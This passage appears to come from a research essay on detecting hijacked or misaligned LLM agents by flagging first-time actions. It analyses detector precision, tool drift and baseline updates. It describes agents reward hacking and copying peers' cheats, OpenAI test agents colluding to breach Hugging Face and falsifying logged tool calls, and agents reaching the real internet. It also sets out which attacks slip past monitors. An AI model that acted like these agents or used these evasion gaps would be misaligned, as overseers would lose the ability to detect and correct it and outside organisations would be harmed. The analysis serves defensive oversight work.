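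Other detectors learn to catch mistakes as much as attacks. To test one called Trajectory Guard, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs, such as a search for new apps during a task about a customer's phone plan. The detector's F1 was 0.88 on one set of these runs and 0.94 on another. It also flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from the RAS-Eval security benchmark and 92% of 184 logs of failures in teams of agents. Neither of the last two sets contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

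TrajAD's test on unfamiliar kinds of work used procedural errors rather than attacks, according to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. An overseer may want to know about such errors, but catching them is weak evidence that a detector would catch a hijacker who makes the agent take harmful actions that look sensible.

### Scores at realistic attack rates

The same paper, by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026), audits eleven evaluations of agent detectors, including those of the five detectors just described. In test sets that contained both harmless and bad runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the runs. None of the evaluations varied that share to test how the detectors would perform if attacks were rare.

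Abbasi and colleagues therefore trained several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. One, which we call the combined detector, counts how often the agent uses each tool and measures ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the tools' results. They set its threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacked runs in its training data.

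The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879. On new runs, it caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs are attacked, an overseer auditing 1,000 runs would get about 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be real attacks (a precision of 0.076).

The standard precision formula can be used to do a similar calculation for other detectors. The sequence model in the table is another of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, and it processes the tools in order. The TraceAegis figures are for DeepSeek-V3, and the Agent-Sentry figures are for its learned version.

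| Detector and test | Bad runs in the test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, hospital | 50% | 96% | 3% | 37% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 50% | 93% | 7% | 21% |
| Agent-Sentry, its developers' runs | 39% | 97% | 4% | 35% |
| Agent-Sentry, original benchmark tasks | 81% | 91% | 36% | 5% |
| Combined detector, AgentDrift | 50% | 77% | 19% | 8% |
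| Sequence model, AgentDrift | 50% | 68% | 5% | 24% |

These rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because the tests used different agents and different kinds of bad runs. At a 2% attack rate, even a false-positive rate of 3% or 4% makes most alerts wrong. That attack rate is high for a company whose agents mostly pay genuine invoices. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of the combined detector's alerts would be correct.

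Precision also depends on which harmless runs a detector judges. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, but 39% of the harmless runs that AgentDrift includes because they are hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A judge that sees only first-time events could lose precision in the same way.

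Attackers who adapt to a detector lower these figures further, and only Dang's evaluation among the eleven tested against such attackers.

### What happens when an agent gains tools

An agent's tools change as its owner connects new services. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from detectors that had learned to recognise them, and left everything else about the runs the same. They compared the combined detector with one that used only the ten behavioural features and ignored which tools the agent had called.

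| Share of calls to known tools | AUROC with tool counts and behaviour | AUROC with behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.879 | 0.830 |
| 78% | 0.853 | 0.830 |
| 48% | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| 23% | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| 0% | 0.787 | 0.830 |

Knowing the tools helped when most calls went to known tools, but the advantage was gone once about half the calls went to unknown ones. Beyond that point, the combined detector did worse than the simpler one. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.192 with all the tools known to 0.657 with none known. The sequence model got even worse: its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737.

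The cause lies in how the combined detector adds up evidence. Its score has the form

score = tool evidence + behavioural evidence + constant.

If a run contains only unknown tools, the count for every known tool is zero. Few training runs looked like that, and the weights learned from the others make the detector treat these zeros as evidence of an attack. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the detector on kinds of work whose tools were all missing from its training, the zeros multiplied its estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, compared with average tool counts. Every such run got the same increase, so it raised the number of alerts without helping separate attacks from harmless runs.

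Suppose a company uses this detector on its invoice agents and then replaces all their tools with ones from another supplier. At a 2% attack rate, false alerts would rise from about 190 to about 640 per 1,000 runs. Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 3% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 2% for runs picked at random. A smaller change of tools would have a smaller effect, but the detector would still become less reliable at a time when unfamiliar tools made supervision more important.

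A simple novelty trigger also raises an alert when an agent uses a new tool, but the alerts stop once the overseer approves the tool and adds it to the baseline. A trained detector with fixed weights treats the tool as unknown in every run until someone retrains the detector. The company should therefore track what share of its agents' calls go to tools in the detector's training data, and retrain the detector well before that share falls to half. Until then, it could check new tools against a list of approved installations instead of counting their unfamiliarity as evidence of an attack.

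Training can also prepare a detector for unknown tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained a second version of the sequence model with a random 20% of the tool names hidden. Its false-positive rate stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 however many names they hid in the test. Its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, so the method prevented the surge in false alarms but couldn't make up for not knowing what the tools did.

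A detector can make more errors on a new kind of work even if it can interpret unfamiliar tools. Another of the detectors represented the full text of each step by its meaning, so a new tool's name still gave it some information. When the researchers tested it on kinds of work absent from its training, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%, and in banking its recall fell to 34.5%. The detector still ranked attacks well above harmless runs, but the old threshold no longer separated the two well.

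The changes in these experiments are more extreme than most real ones. No two of AgentDrift's five kinds of work share a tool, whereas an invoice agent that gains a currency converter keeps its mail client and database. In a comparable test on AgentDojo, the combined detector did not consistently do worse than the simpler one. The size of the effect will therefore vary, and an overseer has to measure it on the company's own agents.

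### Detectors on an unfamiliar benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on 2,686 recorded runs from AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo and tested on other AgentDojo tasks. The attacks in AgentDojo were therefore detectable, but what the detectors had learned from AgentDrift did not help find them.

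This is partly because the detectors had learned how each benchmark was made. A simple text classifier was almost perfect on each benchmark when trained on that same benchmark. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs and in less than 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A real attacker has no reason to use those phrases, and a real invoice agent will mention the year in nearly everything it does.

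This weakens the case for buying a detector based on its public benchmark score. It favours a baseline built from the history of the company's own agents, which doesn't have to carry over from someone else's data. However, the experiment didn't include TraceAegis or Praetor, and a company would still need to test its baseline on attacks against its own agents.

AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. In this test, the model's input included the tools' names and arguments but not their results, so it left out the planted text. The scores may be somewhat inflated because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

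Good ranking still didn't guarantee a manageable number of alerts. AlignmentCheck's standard rule flags a run if any of its actions looks wrong. The precision figures in the table again assume that 2% of runs are hijacked.

| Model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |
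| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |

In Copty and colleagues' test, AlignmentCheck had a false-positive rate of only about 1% with GPT-4o. Almost all the runs it was supposed to leave unflagged in that test were failed attacks rather than ordinary work, so the two results aren't directly comparable. An overseer can't simply adopt either figure, because the false-positive rate depends on both the model and the work it judges.

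Flagging a whole run for one suspicious action also makes long runs prone to false alarms. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless action, it will flag 18% of harmless 20-action runs. Sending the judge only the first-time events in each run would give it fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but it would miss hijacks made up of familiar actions.

### Which hijacks look new

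How many hijacks consist of familiar actions depends on the attacker's goal and on how varied the agent's normal work is. Dang counted the reasons Praetor blocked multi-step attempts to steal data. Some of the blocked attempts used a tool that never appeared in the baseline, and the rest used known tools in a new order.

| Agent | Tool absent from the baseline | Known tool in a new order |
|---|---|---|
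| Customer service | 42% | 58% |
| Database administration | 28% | 72% |
| Operating-system tasks | 15% | 85% |
| Travel planning | 12% | 88% |
| Research | 8% | 92% |

A trigger based only on tool names would have missed more than half of these attacks on every agent. The customer-service agent had 15 tools and the research agent had 64, and when an agent has many tools, a hijacker has less need for one the agent hasn't used before. Adding the order of calls to the baseline caught most of the missed attacks. For example, if an invoice agent had never exported the supplier list straight after opening an email, this would catch planted text that made it do so.

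In a separate experiment, Dang joined malicious endings to normal beginnings to generate 1,000 attempts to steal data. Only 14 followed a sequence that Praetor would allow. Praetor's limits on arguments stopped all 14, for instance because an email address was unlike those in the harmless runs. With so few cases, the true share of such attacks that would get past those limits could be as high as 23%.

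Zavrak's results suggest that other attacks leave the sequence of tools almost unchanged. These results come mainly from RAS-Eval, with 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked runs of 80 tasks. In 82% of the attacked runs, the attacker altered both the inputs and the outputs of tools, for example by replacing a file path the agent was going to use anyway.

Zavrak first gave a detector only metadata: the name of each tool, a numerical fingerprint of its arguments and the length of its response. Its AUROC was 0.898 when the training and test runs included the same tasks, but 0.640 on unseen tasks, because it had largely learned which tools went with which task. A detector that read the content of the arguments and responses scored 0.891 on unseen tasks, and a simpler design using the same content scored 0.975.

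The content scores may be too high. The harmless runs came from eight language models and the attacks targeted only one, so a detector could improve its score by recognising that model's style. Tool names can also be more informative than they were here. On AgentDrift, where tasks in the same field share a set of tools, Abbasi and colleagues scored 0.788 on unseen tasks using only counts of tool names. Even so, the gap between 0.640 and 0.891 is good evidence that a log of tool names omits much of what identifies these attacks.

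A hijack is most likely to make an agent use a tool or sequence of tools for the first time when it adds an extra job, such as deleting records or sending out a customer database. This is least likely when the hijack changes a detail of the agent's current job. For instance, if planted text replaces a supplier's account number, only a trigger that records exact account numbers will detect the change.

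Sometimes the detail an attacker changes is also familiar. In one of Sequeira and colleagues' examples, users sometimes ask an office agent to email a colleague called Lily, so her address is in the baseline. In another run, the user asks the agent only to delete a calendar event, but planted text makes it also email Lily a message the attacker wrote. Agent-Sentry blocks the email because the address came from a tool's result and the user had not asked the agent to write to anyone.

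Attacks that falsify only a tool's output can leave even less for a monitor to detect. They made up 11% of the attacked runs in RAS-Eval. If a compromised database tells the invoice agent that a fake bill from a regular supplier matches a genuine order, the agent may pay the usual account with the usual sequence of calls. Nothing in those calls would set off a novelty trigger or look suspicious to a judge given only the user's request and the agent's actions. To catch the fraud, the company would have to check the order against a record that the attacker couldn't change.

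## Whether misaligned behaviour looks new

In most hijacks, the agent was working for its owner before the hijacker took over, so an overseer can compare its behaviour before and after. A misaligned agent, however, acts on tendencies it acquired in training, so it may have misbehaved since its first day. In that case, its log already contains misconduct, and another bad action looks familiar.

### The argument in four premises

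The argument that novelty reveals misalignment needs four premises.

1. Serious misconduct requires at least one action unlike the agent's earlier ones.
2. The agent's earlier record was good, so the baseline contains no misconduct of the same kind.
3. The difference shows in what the overseer logs, under the labels the overseer has chosen.
4. The alert comes in time to limit the damage, and whoever reviews it recognises the problem.

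The trigger misses an incident if any of these four conditions fails. If each held independently in 75% of serious incidents, all four would hold in only 32%.

All four premises hold for the invoice agent that splits a large bill to avoid human approval if it previously paid every bill in a single payment, the label records the number of payments per invoice, and a reviewer reads the alert in time to stop the remaining payments. If the agent has split bills since its first week, the split will not trigger an alert.

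The premise of a good record usually holds for hijacks. Until the agent reads the planted text, its log records work for its owner, and the attacker generally wants something else. The main exception is a hijack during the cold start. Even when the agent has a good record, a hijack can consist of familiar actions, as the benchmark results showed.

A misaligned agent runs on the same model before and after it misbehaves, so the change is usually in its situation. If ordinary tasks often lead the agent to cheat, its record will already contain cheating. If it misbehaves only in rare circumstances, such as when a task is impossible or when it gains unusual access, its record may be clean and its first serious offence may look new. A novelty trigger is therefore better suited to the second kind of agent, including one that behaves well on purpose while it waits for an opportunity, although such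 an agent could also choose a familiar action or change its behaviour gradually to avoid the trigger.

### Records that already contain cheating

How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

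If a model cheats in a fraction c of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that a baseline of n unreviewed runs contains at least one cheat is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. This chance is over 99% after five runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash. After 100 runs, it is 98% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 55% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A cheat in the baseline makes only later cheats with the same label look familiar, and agents probably cheat less when they pay invoices than in scenarios chosen to test for cheating. But an overseer can't assume that a few hundred unreviewed runs are free of cheating, even with the model that cheats least.

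Checking the runs first helps, but the check will miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an LLM monitor to review agents' reasoning and actions in its tests. It counts a run as cheating if the agent goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cheats that people had found by hand to measure what the monitor missed. AISI still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

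Training can also make misconduct more common before an agent has any record with its eventual owner. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had increased over the training runs. In one case, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

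OpenAI says that most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project. It also says that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts in training, because people often want an agent to find shortcuts. A baseline of past actions has the same problem, since "searches the web" is an innocent label in most jobs and a record full of searches doesn't show which of them broke the rules.

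### Peers that misbehave together

An overseer who doubts an agent's own record might instead compare the agent with similar ones. This works only if the other agents behave well, and agents that can see each other's work may copy each other's misconduct.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

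When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that listed each member's previous code and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents who worked alone but received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and didn't receive it.

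Once the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the file still cheated.

The experiment most relevant to peer baselines used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, leaving 191 free to choose. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the free agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did, or about 57 per network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

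If an overseer of such a network gives all this cheating one label and immediately adds every action to a shared baseline, the planted agent would set off an alert, but the 57 that follow would not. Keeping a separate baseline for each agent would flag each one's first cheat, but it would also flag many harmless actions that an agent was taking for the first time.

That one alert is still useful. Once the overseer confirms the cheat, it should check every agent that could have read it, because seeing a neighbour's cheat was associated with a 22-fold difference in the rate of cheating. Warnings also helped. When the planted honest agents posted that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

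The behaviour did not spread to a second problem in the same networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to invoices.

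The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a similar pattern outside a designed experiment. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their reasoning showed a general inclination to help their peers.

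Comparing each of these agents with the others at that point would have singled out the 50 or so that held back as unusual, because joining the attack was normal.

### Comparison with a trusted policy

If neither an agent's past nor its peers are reliable, the overseer could compare the agent with a version that people have checked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed a test of this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before today's language-model agents existed.

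Researchers trained simulated agents to maximise rewards that only roughly matched what the designers wanted. In a traffic simulation, for example, a reward for high average speed led a capable agent to keep cars from joining the motorway, so the traffic already on it moved fast while other drivers waited. In some simulations, behaviour changed abruptly as the agents became more capable, and the stated reward rose while the real outcome got worse.

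Pan and colleagues then tested whether detectors could tell if an unknown policy was misaligned by comparing it with a trusted one. The detectors measured how much the two policies' action probabilities differed in the same situations. One measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which MI9 later used to compare an agent with its history. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.60 on at least one task, which is close to guessing.

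The failures are sobering because the trusted policy behaved acceptably by design, and the detectors could see the probabilities behind the actions, which a tool log doesn't contain. A likely reason for the failures is that a policy can differ from a trusted one by being better. For example, an invoice agent that starts catching duplicate bills differs from its predecessor.

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed looking for unusual causes inside a model instead of unusual outputs. An action that looks ordinary could raise an alarm if the model produced it for an unfamiliar reason. Later detectors such as TraceAegis and Praetor compare behaviour with a trusted record, but they were tested mostly on attacks and planted errors. No published experiment seems to have measured how well the novelty of tool calls identifies misaligned agents, so the best evidence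 comes from incidents.

### What was new in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's dated list of events before and during the Hugging Face intrusion contains many firsts. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could install software from an internal package store, and on 20 April one wrote a file there, the first known case. The first message to other agents appeared on 12 May. On 26 May, agents wrote to an outside platform, and on 26 June they created administrator accounts in the store. They first obtained internal data from Hugging Face on 11 July.

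OpenAI compiled this list afterwards and doesn't report running a novelty trigger. A trigger that recorded which kinds of action agents took in the store would probably have fired on 20 April, 90 days before the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the intrusion. However, one stray file is a weak sign, and METR reports that the July tests alone launched tens of thousands of agents. A reviewer with thousands of harmless first-time actions to read might well have dismissed the file.

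The administrator accounts would have been a much better signal. Agents that only install packages don't need to create them, so this should be very rare in a record of harmless activity. An alert on 26 June would have come two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's internal data.

The events of July also show how early misconduct weakens later comparisons. OpenAI rebuilt the package store after a failure and put it back into use on 6 July. Two days later, agents began exchanging messages through it again in a different form. A baseline covering May and June would already have contained agents leaving messages in the store, so only a fairly detailed label would have marked the July messages as new. Some of the agents ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier messages circulated.

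AISI's incident in the same month happened in a test that allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* gives more detail on the 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs that Bhushan described. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project also invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

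The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI doesn't say whether its software compared the traffic with past traffic, and a fixed rule against Tor could have produced the same alert.

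A trigger based on web domains would probably have been useless in this test, because the agents had permission to fetch tools from the open internet and would have kept visiting new sites. One based on a label such as "sends a message to a person outside the test" would probably have fired before the Tor alert, since attacking a simulated network doesn't require writing to strangers. But AISI hadn't expected the agents to target real people, so it might not have thought to include that label.

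One agent also left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. If all the runs had shared a baseline, those accounts would have counted as new only the first time they appeared.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. It gives few details about each case, partly to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't tell which actions were new.

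Fortune reported that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and that the police criticised a two-month delay before they heard about it. An agent that browses the web routinely visits new sites but doesn't routinely submit forms to the police, so a trigger that recorded the type of organisation and the type of action would probably have flagged the tip.

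*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, which Anthropic found only when it searched its old records. In each, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, went unnoticed until August because the search had missed a set of transcripts.

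Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious as those. A person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 working years.

The scan did not need the agent's action history. A test that should be offline has no permitted destinations, so its first outside contact is both new and forbidden. Such tests should therefore be well suited to a novelty trigger. The 9.2 million flags don't contradict this, because a web address can appear in a transcript without the agent connecting to it, and Anthropic included many kinds of transcript besides those of offline tests. Checking actual network connections would probably have produced far fewer alerts.

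Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that a cloud firewall exposed misconduct by ROME, an agent model they were training. The firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring, and when the researchers matched the times of the violations with the training records, they found that the agent's own tool calls had caused them. The firewall detected the violations by applying security rules, so the case shows that network monitoring worked but is only indirect evidence that misaligned behaviour looks new.

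The table compares the cases that have a known alarm. The third column is inference, because none of the organisations reports testing a novelty trigger on these events.

| Case | What raised the alarm | First-time event that might have raised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, as OpenAI saw them | Unusual calls to identity services | New administrator accounts | 8 days after they first obtained Hugging Face's internal data |
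| The same agents, as Hugging Face saw them | Several security signals taken together | Its own servers using credentials in new ways | About 2 days until it cut off access |
| AISI's test | Traffic through Tor | A message to a person outside the test | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic's January test | A search of old transcripts | A connection from a test meant to be offline | About 7 months |
| ROME | Firewall alerts | A connection to a forbidden system | Not reported |

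In all five rows, the agent did something its ordinary work didn't require, which supports the premise that serious misconduct involves a new kind of action. But organisations tend to find the incidents that stand out. An invoice agent that favours one supplier through ordinary payments would probably never appear in such a table.

### Logs that agents can falsify

A novelty trigger depends on the recorded call being the one that ran. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the Hugging Face intrusion, gave reason to trust these records. It includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception, but no agent in them effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The catalogue concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 25.

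The Hugging Face agents' behaviour weakened that conclusion. METR examined about 1,300 of their transcripts and found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96, or about 7%. Some commands recorded in these transcripts were not the ones that had run. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out larger ones that it missed. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR says agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

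The agents aimed to deceive the software that scored their tests, and METR found no case where their reasoning mentioned deceiving people. Such deception could still defeat a novelty trigger, because an agent that can replace what the log shows can make a new action look familiar.

Before the agents could falsify the log, they had to prepare with actions that did appear in their transcripts. Those actions were probably new for most of the agents, so the trigger would have had one chance to fire before the log became unreliable. A company can also keep a separate record outside the agent's reach, such as the bank's list of payments or the firewall's list of connections, and check the log against it.

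### Alerts that people misread

On 27 June, before the alert of 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the cyber-security tests and discovered that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.

The store failed late on 4 July, and monitoring raised another alert the next day. This time staff found the unauthorised administrator access, took the store offline and repaired the flaws they knew about. Senior staff responsible for incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next day. The company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs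 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Reviewers might have responded the same way to an extra alert about a first-time event. Agents in the tests were supposed to attack software, so reviewers had an innocent explanation for almost any odd behaviour. To see the problem on 27 June, a reviewer needed to ask whether the task permitted agents to attack this particular system, which it did not. Reviewers would get that question from the mandate rather than from a note that the behaviour is new.

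Something similar happened at Hugging Face, the target of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to anomaly detection in which a language model separates real signals from daily noise. The combination of signals revealed the intrusion, which fits experience with systems like Hopper. But by then the intruders had moved through several of the company's systems over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but no person or system raised their priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

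OpenAI's main response was to expand the monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It says that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because METR found that the agents often discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and gives no false-positive rate. The monitor assesses what agents are trying to do, whether or not they have done it before, so it can catch an agent that misbehaves habitually.

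OpenAI staff are also now supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing, and this rule would have required them to stop the test. A company could apply the same rule to the few first-time events that would be hard to undo, such as an agent creating an administrator account.

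## Slow change and how the baseline is updated

An invoice agent's work changes over the years, so the company has to decide how to update the agent's baseline. A frozen baseline stays as it was when someone last reviewed it. As suppliers come and go, more of the agent's legitimate work falls outside it, and AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. A rolling baseline continually includes recent behaviour, which prevents most of these false alarms. But any change that is slow enough also becomes part of the baseline, including a gradual slide into misconduct.

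Security systems have long had this problem. *Comprehensive Security Framework for Global Threads Analysis* (2009) attributes most false positives in anomaly detection to changes in normal behaviour, and *METANOIA* (2025) presents an intrusion detector that keeps learning in order to reduce them. In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, Shi, Xiang and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the normal readings in a water-treatment system's training data. On later normal readings from the same system, four of five detectors flagged 78–80%, while the fifth flagged 1.3%.

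In tests by Shi and colleagues on 15 combinations of detector and dataset, updating the baseline helped only in some cases. The average AUROC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with regular updates to every combination, and 0.809 with updates to only the seven whose typical readings had moved far from the baseline. The other eight all did worse with updates, and in the worst case AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.518. Updates can also make a long attack part of the baseline, even if they pause while alarms are frequent. The rule for choosing which combinations to update used each complete recording, which an overseer watching live would not have, and on a separate set of short recordings only 5 of the 17 updates it recommended helped. Still, the results support updating a baseline when there is evidence that normal work has changed, rather than on a schedule alone.

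### What has changed

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many things that can shift after deployment, including users, retrieved documents, tools and the model itself. The company's response should depend on the cause.

| What changes | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The company opens an office in Brazil and gains new suppliers | Review the new destinations and add them |
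| Model | The provider replaces the model behind the agent | Test the agent again and rebuild its statistics |
| Memory | A saved note about one odd invoice leads the agent to skip a check on others | Correct or clear the memory |
| Deliberate change | A misaligned agent gradually sends more business to one supplier | Stop the agent and investigate |

A company may not know that the model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a probable case. The researchers ran the same experiment eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the same dated version of GPT-4o. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers conclude that OpenAI must have changed the model silently. A fault in the experiment could also produce exact zeros, although they checked that the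 procedure and the model's address were the same.

An agent's memory can change its behavior even if its model stays the same. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) suggests that old material gradually fills the model's context window and obscures relevant information. The agent's outputs also become its inputs, so one needlessly long answer can lead to more.

The company can often separate these causes by giving the agent old invoices in a test environment. If the agent handles them as it did before, the change is probably in the work it receives rather than in the agent itself. If it handles them differently, the company can repeat the test with the agent's memory cleared. If the difference then disappears, it came from the memory; otherwise, it probably came from the model or its instructions. Deliberate change is harder to identify this way, because a misaligned agent may recognise the test and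 behave well in it.

### When a new item becomes familiar

If the baseline is a list, such as the domains an agent has contacted, the overseer needs a rule for adding to it.

| Rule | When an item counts as known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One use | As soon as the agent has used it | An alert that nobody reads has the same effect as an approval |
| Review | Once a person has approved it | Unreviewed items pile up |
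| Expiring approval | From approval until a set date | Staff have to review familiar items again |

NabaOS documents the one-use rule. When its monitor raises an alert about a new tool or file path, that same use adds the item to the known set, so later uses raise no alert. A new domain triggers a medium-severity alert, which goes to the log and a chat channel but doesn't stop the agent.

Suppose a hijacked invoice agent uploads suppliers' bank details to a criminal's domain on each of 20 working days. Under this rule, the first upload raises an alert, one of about 400 that day across the company's 500 agents. Staff have time to open only 40, chosen at random, so there is about a 10% chance that someone opens this one. Nobody does. By the second day the domain is in the known set, so the other 19 uploads raise no alert.

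If each upload raised a new alert until someone made a decision, and staff still opened a tenth of all alerts, the chance of opening at least one of the 20 would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). That figure is optimistic, because repeated alerts about other unreviewed items would compete for the same staff time. With 360 unopened alerts a day, the backlog would reach 7,200 after 20 days. A better system would keep one open case for each new item, count how often the agent uses it, and list sensitive and heavily used items first, so that a domain that has received 20 files in a month would be easy to notice.

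A deadline can also prevent a flag that nobody reviews from being treated as approved. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor that quarantines an agent if a flag remains unresolved for 2, 5 or 14 days, depending on how risky the agent is. If the company applied this rule to every new destination, it would soon stop most of the invoice agents. The company could instead block only the unreviewed destination, and only for actions such as file uploads.

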